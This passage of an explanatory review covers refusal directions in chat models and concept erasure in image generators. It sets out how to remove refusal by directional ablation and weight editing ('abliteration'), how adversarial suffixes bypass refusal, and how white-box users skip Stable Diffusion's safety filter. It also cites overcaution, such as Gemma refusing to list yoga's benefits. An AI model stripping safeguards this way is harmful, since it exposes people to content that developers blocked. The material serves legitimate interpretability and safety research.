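# Refusal directions in language models and concept erasure in image generators: a comparison

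## What refusal and concept erasure are

Refusal is a chat model's behaviour of declining requests that its developers consider harmful. Concept erasure is an edit to an image generator that stops it producing a chosen thing, such as nudity, a cartoon character or the style of a living artist. (Researchers also use the name for deleting linear information from a language model's internal representations, which is a separate subject.) Both are used because models trained on enormous collections of internet text and pictures learn a good deal that their developers do not want to make available to the public. Both also place the safeguard in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a separate program.

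### Inside a chat model

A chat model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes by predicting one token at a time. Its network is a transformer, a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. More generally, any vector that a network computes while processing an input is an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions:

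$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ when layer $l$ begins. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up in a table. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from that position and earlier ones. The MLP, a small network, then processes each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector, so whatever an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

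A network with only this prediction training has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Refusal comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune the model in several rounds to get it to answer harmless requests and decline harmful ones. They also teach it a template, with special markers that show where the user's request ends and the reply begins.

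Finding refusal inside such a model usually relies on the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction. In 2013, researchers working on word vectors found that subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "woman" from "man". A single vector could therefore turn a male word into its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the current form of the idea to a 2022 claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. If that holds for a concept, one can measure the concept by checking how far an activation points along its direction, and change the model's behaviour by adding that direction to the activation. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers changed Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour in this way by increasing the activation of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge,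 which made the model's output drift towards the bridge.

The strong version of the idea, which covers every feature a network uses, is false. Transformers represent the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version covers only some features, and Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could refute it, since support for one concept in one model is weak evidence about other concepts or models. Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. A linear classifier reading the activations of a model trained on the board game Othello was only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours".

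A claim that some behaviour has a direction needs testing in particular models, preferably by intervening on the activations and watching what the model does. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models this way and found a refusal direction in each. Removing it largely stops the model from refusing.

### Inside an image generator

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. The best-known open example is Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design it follows. Stable Diffusion generates a picture roughly as follows.

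A text encoder first turns the prompt into a text embedding, which is a list of vectors, one per token. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) lists 123 million parameters for the encoder and about 860 million for the U-Net, the network that makes the image by denoising.

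The U-Net does not work on pixels. A separate autoencoder compresses each training image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent $z$. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent and asks the U-Net to predict that noise from the noisy latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text embedding $c$. The training loss is the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

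To generate an image, the model reverses this process. It starts with pure noise, predicts the noise, removes some of it, and repeats, usually for tens of steps and sometimes as many as a thousand. A decoder then turns the final latent into an image.

The prompt enters the picture through layers called cross-attention. Each computes three sets of vectors. Queries come from the image in progress, one for every location, while keys and values come from the text embedding, one of each for every token:

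$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,c, \quad V = W_V\,c, \qquad \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The term $\varphi(z_t)$ is the U-Net's internal features of the image, and $d$ is the length of a key. Multiplying a location's query with the keys determines how much weight each token gets at that location, and the location receives the tokens' values according to those weights. For a prompt about a cat on a sofa, the region where the cat is forming takes most of its text information from the value vector for "cat". (A chat model's attention has the same form, except that queries, keys and values all come from one text.) The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ process only text, and in a U-Net every word of the prompt affects the image only through them. That makes them an obvious place to intervene to stop a word from having its usual effect.

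A plain conditional model often follows its prompt only loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blank out the condition at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each step of generation they run it both ways and combine the two predictions with a weight $w$:

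$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Writing $\alpha = 1+w$ and collecting terms gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference the prompt makes to the model's prediction. With $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\alpha = 1$ the model uses its ordinary conditional prediction. Values above 1 exaggerate whatever distinguishes the prompted image from an unprompted one, which improves individual images but makes them less varied. The default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is 7. A negative coefficient would push the image away from the prompt's content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, an early erasure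 method that trains this reversed push into the weights.

Many recent image generators no longer use a U-Net. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that an ordinary transformer could replace it, and Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, build on that result. They join text tokens and image tokens into a single sequence in which each token can attend to all the others. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Baek, Lew and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text vectors therefore change during generation, whereas in a U-Net the text influences the image but the image does not influence the text. These newer models are also usually trained with flow matching, in which the network learns the straight-line velocity from image to noise instead of the noise alone. Text encoders have grown too. The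 model in Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) takes its text vectors from Qwen3-VL, a frozen vision-language model that can read images as well as text.

Many erasure methods built for the U-Net do not carry over directly to the newer design, according to *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), which proposes a method for both designs. Researchers do not yet agree on where to intervene instead. In the *Uni-AdaVD* experiments, swapping the value vectors of "cat" and "dog" inside FLUX changed the animal in the picture, while swapping the keys did little. Baek and colleagues worked on the keys, citing earlier findings that the keys of text tokens influence the image most.

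In another respect, the newer design brings image generators closer to chat models, because a diffusion transformer also has a residual stream. Baek and colleagues tested whether FLUX's internal activations showed that an object in the prompt would be missing from the picture. Classifiers using the keys of that object's token detected the omission with up to 91% accuracy. The researchers then subtracted the average key when the object was present from the average when it was missing, and added the resulting direction during generation. On prompts naming two to six objects, FLUX's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.61. Arditi and colleagues used the same estimate, a difference in means, for refusal.

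### Why developers wanted safety in the weights

The first public version of Stable Diffusion had a safeguard outside the image model, a filter that checked finished images. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out how it operated from the published code. The filter ran each image through CLIP and compared the resulting vector with 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. If the similarity to any of them passed a threshold, the user got a black image. Three further vectors, all concerning children, made the thresholds stricter when an image came close to them. The developers had published the vectors without saying what they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered the words behind them and found that all 17 concerned sexual content, so the filter did not check for violence.

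The developers could have fixed the filter's coverage, but its position, separate from the generator, was a deeper weakness. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a filter between the model and the public. Anyone who downloads the model has white-box access, meaning they have the weights and can read and change what happens inside the model, so they can run the generator without the filter. Gandikota and colleagues gave this as a reason for putting the safeguard elsewhere. A white-box user can likewise leave out a chat model's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

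Rando and colleagues thought that developers would do better to clean the training data than to filter outputs. Stable Diffusion 2.0's developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data, and the training run took 150,000 hours of GPU time. Gandikota and colleagues then gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts from a benchmark designed around prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 of version 1.4's images and 417 of version 2.0's. Nearly halving the number is a real gain, but a modest one for that much compute, and a developer who finds a problem after training cannot easily repeat the run. Editing the finished weights looked like it would take far less compute, and it left no separate filter for users to remove.

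### Safeguards that run in opposite directions

Developers trained chat models to refuse without specifying how the network should do it. Researchers later found a direction that carries much of this behaviour, and removing it removes a safeguard. Concept erasure instead adds a safeguard by editing an image generator. Someone picks a concept, works out how the model represents it or responds to it, and changes the weights so that the concept no longer appears.

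Deleting refusal from a chat model resembles erasing a concept from an image generator in method, because both identify something in the model and alter weights to remove it. Its effect, however, is more like recovering an erased concept, since it brings back outputs that a developer meant to block. If a small, clean edit can delete refusal, the chat model's block on those outputs is easy to remove. A similar edit that erases a concept from an image generator counts as a success, provided the concept can't be recovered.

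### Removal and suppression

Whether an output can come back after an edit depends on whether the edit suppressed or removed it. Suppression prevents the output but leaves the underlying ability in the model, while removal eliminates the ability itself. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction for machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something. The paper uses "removal" more narrowly, to mean eliminating the influence of particular training examples, and the standard way to be sure of that is to train a new model without them.

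Even retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted data may not stop the output. If a developer deletes every record of one person's phone number and retrains a language model, the new model will still learn the format of phone numbers and may produce that one. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem in CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data included no unlicensed studio pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw a recognisable version of him because he appears in people's holiday photographs. A developer could instead train the existing language model to decline requests for the phone number, but the number may then remain in the weights.

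They conclude that most unlearning methods for generative models are really suppression and have more in common with alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend. Refusal fits that description. Nobody designed it to make a model ignorant of what it declines to discuss, and a model needs some grasp of a request to recognise it as harmful. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), classifies training a model to answer "I don't know" as suppression. It adds that recent findings suggest many methods *intended* to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

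Claims about erasure have often been bolder. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their method removes the concept from the model's parameters, "making it safe to distribute its weights", and that even a user who has those weights cannot easily get round it. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of erasure methods, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe the aim more cautiously, as suppressing a model's ability to express a concept. They note that the approach assumes concepts are at least partly separate from one another inside the network.

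Ordinary prompts cannot show whether a concept has been removed from a model or only suppressed, because the model may produce the same harmless picture in either case. If the concept is gone from the weights, however, an unusual input alone should not bring it back, and teaching it again should take about as much work as teaching it to a model that never had it.

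## How one direction controls refusal

A chat model that refuses a request may still be able to answer it. One way to test this is to switch off refusal inside the model and read its response. Arditi and colleagues did this in June 2024 with 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The figures below therefore describe models from 2023 and early 2024, and the method has much less effect on some newer ones. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) removed a single direction from Qwen3 models. Harmful answers rose from 20% to 80% of requests in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but reached only 7% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 6% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

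### Finding the direction

The method needs a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from collections that researchers use to test safety training, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a public dataset of everyday requests. They used another 32 of each kind to choose between candidate directions, then tested the chosen direction on instructions they had not used in either step.

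They ran each model on both training sets and recorded the residual stream at the chat template's markers between the request and the reply. At that point the model has read the whole request and has not yet written anything. For each layer $l$ and each of these token positions $i$, they subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a difference in means:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmful}} x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{harmless}} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

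Averaging cancels much of what is specific to a single instruction, such as its topic or wording, and keeps the consistent differences between the two sets. The length of the resulting vector is the distance between the two averages.

A model with 80 layers yields several hundred such vectors, and generating full replies to compare them all would take a long time. Each model begins most of its refusals in one or two ways, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", so the researchers used the probability of the first token of those phrases as a good guide to whether a refusal was coming. With this measure, they tested how well removing each vector from the activations suppressed refusal of the held-out harmful instructions. They chose the vector that worked best, provided that adding it made the model likely to refuse harmless instructions and removing it left the model's predictions on harmless instructions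 almost unchanged.

They also ruled out the final layers. A direction found there might represent little more than the word "I", and removing it would stop the model from producing its usual refusal wording without affecting whatever led to the refusal. The directions they chose came from layers between about a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the network.

### Adding and ablating

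Let $r$ be the chosen vector and $\hat r$ the same vector rescaled to length 1. The first intervention, a form of steering, adds $r$ to the residual stream at the layer it came from, at every token position:

$$x' = x + r$$

The second, directional ablation, subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along $\hat r$:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} x$$

The product $\hat r^{\top}x$ is a single number, the component of $x$ along $\hat r$. Multiplying it by $\hat r$ gives a vector, which the formula subtracts from $x$. Arditi and colleagues applied this subtraction at every position in every layer, before and after the attention step.

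A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Take $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and an activation $x = (1.4, 5.2)$. The component of $x$ along $\hat r$ is

$$0.6 \times 1.4 + 0.8 \times 5.2 = 0.84 + 4.16 = 5$$

The part to subtract is therefore $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, and the ablated activation is $(1.4, 5.2) - (3, 4) = (-1.6, 1.2)$. Its component along $\hat r$ is $-0.96 + 0.96 = 0$. Ablation leaves everything at right angles to $\hat r$ unchanged. That is only one dimension in this example, but in a real residual stream it is all but one of thousands.

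Subtracting $r$, the reverse of the first intervention, can also suppress refusal. Suppose harmful requests in the example have an average component of 5 along $\hat r$ and harmless ones an average of 1, so $r$ has length 4. Adding $r$ takes a typical harmless request from 1 to 5, the harmful average. Subtracting it takes a typical harmful request from 5 to 1, as intended. But it also takes a typical harmless request from 1 to −3, a value the later layers would not normally receive, whereas ablation sets the component to 0 for both kinds of request.

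The same difference appeared in real models. Subtraction and ablation each cut Llama-3 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests to about 1%, but subtraction made the model worse than ablation did at predicting the original model's replies to harmless requests. The loss on those replies (lower is better) was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

### From activations to weights

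Directional ablation changes the activations every time the model runs. Editing the weights once gives the same result, because the residual stream is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of the attention and MLP steps. Each output has the form $Wt$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $t$ is the input to it. If no term in the sum has a component along $\hat r$, the total has none either. The edit therefore removes that component from each matrix:

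$$W' = W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top} W$$

An edit to the weights that removes the refusal direction has to cover every matrix that writes to the residual stream: the embedding table, the position embedding table if the model has one, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP steps. It also has to cover any biases, which are constant vectors that those steps add.

To see that the two methods agree exactly, take one step that adds $Wt$ to a residual stream $x_{\text{pre}}$, and ablate the result:

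$$x'_{\text{post}} = (x_{\text{pre}} + Wt) - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}(x_{\text{pre}} + Wt) = \big(x_{\text{pre}} - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x_{\text{pre}}\big) + \big(W - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W\big)t$$

If ablation has already acted on everything written earlier, $x_{\text{pre}}$ has no component along $\hat r$, so $\hat r^{\top}x_{\text{pre}} = 0$ and the first bracket is just $x_{\text{pre}}$. That leaves

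$$x'_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{pre}} + W't$$

which is what the edited model computes without any intervention. The embedding is the first thing in the stream, so the argument begins there and carries on one step at a time to the last layer. At each step the two models have the same residual stream, and so they feed the same $t$ into the next matrix. The proof would fail if the edit covered only one layer, since other layers could still write along $\hat r$.

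In the numerical example, if $(1.4, 5.2)$ were a column of $W$, the edit would change it to $(-1.6, 1.2)$, just as ablation changed the activation. The formula subtracts a rank-one matrix from $W$, meaning one whose columns are all multiples of $\hat r$. The edit is also closed-form, meaning that it comes directly from a formula, without training. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, write the edit as $W \mapsto (I - \hat r\hat r^{\top})W$ and use its popular name, abliteration, though they describe refusal as depending on a single direction only "to first order".

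### What happened to refusal

Arditi and colleagues first tried ablation on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, such as fraud, malware and disinformation. Without ablation, the models refused nearly all of the instructions. The researchers scored each reply twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content. For Llama-3 8B, ablation reduced the share of replies containing a refusal phrase from 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe from 97% to 15%.

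The two scores can disagree. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited Llama-3 70B explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. The edited Qwen 72B first declined one request, then gave an outline anyway. Counting refusal phrases alone would have misjudged both replies.

Adding the direction had the opposite effect, making the models refuse when tested on 100 harmless Alpaca instructions that they normally answer. Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous, and declined to list present continuous verbs, saying that such a list would be illegal and unethical.

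Ablation removes the refusal direction without showing the model any harmful answers, so the content of its new replies must come from what it had already learned. Fine-tuning can also undo refusal. After the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests with answers, it refused none of the test requests. Because those training examples contained harmful answers, ablation is better evidence than fine-tuning that safety training had suppressed harmful outputs but left the original model able to produce them.

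The researchers then tested the edited models on 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, which uses a classifier to count how often a model complies. HarmBench's standard setup includes each model's default system prompt, but a user with access to the weights can omit it, so the researchers also tested the edited models without it.

| Model | Original, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
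|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made a large difference to Llama-2 and very little to Qwen. The wording of their default prompts does not seem to explain much of this. Llama-2's contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's contains only an instruction to be helpful, but giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered their compliance only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B. Across 12 different system prompts, the edited Llama-2 7B complied 30.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points, while the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation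 of 5.9 points. The researchers suspect that Llama-2 models respond more to system-level instructions, though they did not study this systematically.

### What else changed

An edit that wrecked a model would also stop it refusing, so the researchers tested the edited models' general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8, against 79.9 for the original. It scored 71.5 against 71.8 on ARC, a test of school science, and 90.8 against 91.2 on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Most of the other models' scores changed as little. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, falling from 48.1 to 41.8 on GSM8K and losing two points on MMLU.

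Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points for all 13 models. Many of its questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited version accepted it and suggested reasons for a cover-up. Rejecting a false premise seems to depend partly on the same direction as refusal, though the two aren't quite the same.

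In other checks on Llama-3 8B, the edited model still wrote out a standard refusal sentence when a user asked for one, which showed that the edit had not just blocked certain words. Its replies to ordinary requests were often identical to the original model's.

### Why a string of gibberish can switch refusal off

A user without access to a model's weights can sometimes defeat refusal by adding an adversarial suffix to the end of a harmful request. The suffix is a string found by automated search, and it is usually meaningless to a human reader. On HarmBench, suffixes tailored to each request got Qwen 7B to comply 79.5% of the time, about as often as the weight edit did. Arditi and colleagues wanted to know whether a suffix, which leaves the weights unchanged, affects the same direction.

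"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studies how adversarial suffixes bypass refusal in Qwen 1.8B, the smallest model in the paper. From 100 suffixes, the researchers selected one that worked on many different requests. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model alone, with this suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It was high for the harmful instructions alone and with the random suffix, but the adversarial suffix lowered it close to the level of harmless instructions.

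The researchers traced part of the drop to attention. Each attention step has several heads that work in parallel, and each head takes information from different tokens. The researchers identified the eight heads that wrote most strongly along the refusal direction when the model processed a harmful instruction. These heads normally drew on the instruction's tokens, but the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to itself, and they then wrote much less along the direction.

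The result rests on one suffix and one small model. Suffixes that work across many requests were hard to find, and the researchers did not put the direction back to see whether refusal returned. Later work supports the basic finding. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) studied 10,000 suffixes for each of four models and found that how far a suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction was the strongest predictor overall of whether it would work on new requests. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found that even without a suffix, harmful requests in languages with little training data can fail to activate the direction strongly.

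### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary for refusal, because the models mostly stop refusing when it is removed, and sufficient, because adding it makes them refuse requests they would otherwise answer. These results show that the direction has a causal role, since changing it would not affect the models' behavior if it merely accompanied refusal.

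To test whether removing any direction would suppress refusal, Winninger ablated up to ten random directions. The refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B did not change, but the 1.7B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 22% to 45%.

The direction is neither necessary nor sufficient for refusal in the strict logical sense. The edited Llama-2 70B had no component along the direction anywhere in its residual stream, yet with its system prompt it complied with only 4.4% of the HarmBench requests, so something else must have stopped it on the rest. The direction also produces refusal only in combination with the rest of a chat model. Arditi and colleagues found that in four base models, which have had only prediction training, harmful text activates the direction almost as it does in the corresponding chat models, but base models do not refuse. Safety training apparently used a direction that was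 already there and taught the network to respond to it with a refusal.

The experiments also leave open whether the direction is the only one that works. The researchers searched for a vector that suppresses refusal when ablated and causes it when added. They found one in every model they tried, and it worked on requests the search never used. Other vectors might have the same effects, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct ones that all act like a single control. Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and say that their way of extracting the direction is probably not the best. They also caution that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

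### What the direction might represent

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does. Arditi and colleagues say its meaning is unclear and it might represent harm or danger, or nothing that has a simple name. Their data cannot settle this because the models refused almost all of the harmful instructions and answered almost all of the harmless ones. The average difference between the two sets could therefore reflect the harmfulness of the request, the coming refusal, or both.

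The base models are evidence that the direction represents harm, since a direction that responds to harmful text in a model without refusal training presumably represents something about the text. But the edited Llama-3 8B could apparently still recognise harmful requests. When asked which of five requests it should accept, it chose the same ones as the original model, though its reasons made little sense. That is a single example, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, have since found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

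The format of a question also affects refusal. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, once as open questions and once as multiple choice. For questions that the model usually refused in open form, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12. With answer options it was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless text, and the model almost always picked a letter. If the direction detected harmful subject matter, the similarity should have been about the same for both versions. However, they computed the direction from requests the model had refused and requests it had not, which may bias it towards refusal. They also found that removing the direction hardly changed which letter the model chose, so the model's knowledge of the answer does not seem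 to depend on it.

The direction may partly represent declining in general. Chat models also decline questions that are ambiguous or that they lack the knowledge to answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) computed one direction for each of these cases and one for harmful requests, mainly in Qwen3-4B. Steering with any of the three directions also affected the other kinds of declining, and the directions shared a component.

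The 2024 method may not isolate refusal cleanly. It takes harmful and harmless instructions from different datasets, so the average difference between them can pick up unrelated contrasts, such as differences in writing style. Itai and colleagues instead wrote pairs of instructions that share a template and differ only in the part that should make the model decline. Directions from these pairs changed the model's behaviour more, at the same strength, than directions from unmatched datasets. The unrelated contrasts seem to weaken the direction's effect rather than produce it.

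## Whether refusal needs more than one direction

Since 2024, researchers have reported cones of refusal directions, sets of seven directions that work better together than one, and a different direction for each kind of refusal. Several of these results do not necessarily correct the finding that one direction is enough, because they address different questions. One question is how many directions represent refusal, meaning how many carry information about whether and why a model will refuse. Another is how many are enough to control refusal, by making the model refuse more or less often. A third is how many must be removed before the model stops refusing altogether.

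The number of directions needed can depend on whether the goal is to represent, cause or end refusal. Suppose an invented model refuses whenever either of two components of its residual stream exceeds 2. Requests about fraud have components (6, 0), requests about weapons have (0, 6), and harmless requests have (0, 0). Two directions represent refusal in this model, but one is enough to cause it, since adding 6 to either component makes the model refuse everything. Ablating the first component ends refusal only for fraud. With equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests, the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests is (3, 3). Ablating that direction turns (6, 0) into (3, −3) and (0, 6) into (−3, 3), and the model still refuses both because each has a component above 2. Ablating any other single direction would also leave the model refusing at least one of the two kinds of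 request.

### Zero may not be the neutral value

Ablation can also fail by moving activations to the wrong place along the right direction. It sets the component along that direction to zero, which assumes that zero means "no refusal". Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) pointed out in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that nothing guarantees this. A model's activations often lie far from zero, and harmless requests may have a sizeable component along the refusal direction. In the earlier numerical example of ablation, the average component was 1 for harmless requests and 5 for harmful ones. Ablation moved both to 0, which was not typical of either group.

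An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. In the affine account, the constant comes from the harmless average, $\mu_-$. With $r$ as the difference in means, the amount of refusal in an activation $x$ is

$$a(x) = \frac{r^{\top}(x-\mu_-)}{\|r\|^2}$$

This is 0 at the harmless average and 1 at the harmful average. To set it to a chosen value $\alpha$, Marshall and colleagues use

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x + \hat r\,\hat r^{\top}\mu_- + \alpha r$$

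The first subtraction is ordinary ablation. The next term adds back the average component of harmless requests, and the last adds an amount of refusal that the experimenter chooses. In the numerical example, every request ends up with a component of 1 when $\alpha = 0$ and 5 when $\alpha = 1$, whatever it had before. Steering by addition keeps only $x + \alpha r$, so its result still depends on the request's original refusal component.

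Marshall and colleagues tested the affine method on ten models. In Llama-3 8B, it brought the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests much closer together at each value of $\alpha$ than addition did, though they did not match exactly. The method's advantage was clearest in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network that uses a running state instead of attention. Ablation alone reduced its output to digits and fragments of words, while the affine method produced coherent text. After inspecting the activations, the researchers concluded that ablation was too strong a change for this model, though not for Llama-2. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) also lists as a weakness of ordinary ablation that the refusal direction contains part of the harmless average.

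The affine account still uses one direction but changes where an activation ends up along it. So if a model produces nonsense under ablation, that alone is not evidence that refusal needs more directions.

### Cones of directions

Instead of taking a difference in means, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions with gradient descent, which starts from a random vector and adjusts it in small steps to reduce a loss. The three parts of their loss trained the vector so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, ablating it would make the model answer harmful ones, and ablating it would leave replies to harmless requests unchanged.

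In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models, ablating these new directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, with fewer side effects. Qwen2.5 14B scored 70.8 on TruthfulQA before ablation, 63.3 with the difference in means ablated and 67.9 with the new direction ablated. Across seven models, the drop in TruthfulQA score was about 40% smaller on average with the new directions. Some of the drop that earlier work found therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the refusal direction.

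The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that work. They trained a set of vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, so that every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

would also control refusal, apart from the case where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. These combinations form a cone. The coefficients cannot be negative because a negative one could push against refusal while the others pushed towards it.

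The researchers tested 256 directions sampled from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tried. As dimensions were added, more of the sampled directions suppressed refusal poorly. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B).

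Each good direction in a five-dimensional cone can control refusal on its own, so the cone shows that many directions work, not that five are needed together. This makes control by one direction look easier, but it also makes it less likely that any particular vector is *the* representation of refusal.

### Why right angles do not mean independence

Two directions at right angles may not be separate mechanisms even if each can switch refusal off, because ablating one can affect the other in later layers. At the point of the intervention, ablating a direction $v$ leaves the component along any direction $r$ at right angles to it unchanged. But if a later layer reads the component along $v$ and writes a similar amount along $r$, ablating $v$ also reduces what appears along $r$ further on. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B when they trained a refusal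 direction at right angles to the difference in means and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other in any layer examined. After adding this requirement to the loss, they still found several directions that suppressed refusal better than random vectors did, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last.

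When the researchers ablated these directions together in Gemma 2 2B, compliance with harmful requests rose with each one added, and ablating four or more raised it further than ablating the difference in means alone. Ablating several differences in means taken from different layers brought no such gain. This is better evidence for separate mechanisms than the cones are, because it shows that the directions' effects add up. But the researchers measured independence only at the last token of the request. They also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

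### What extra directions add

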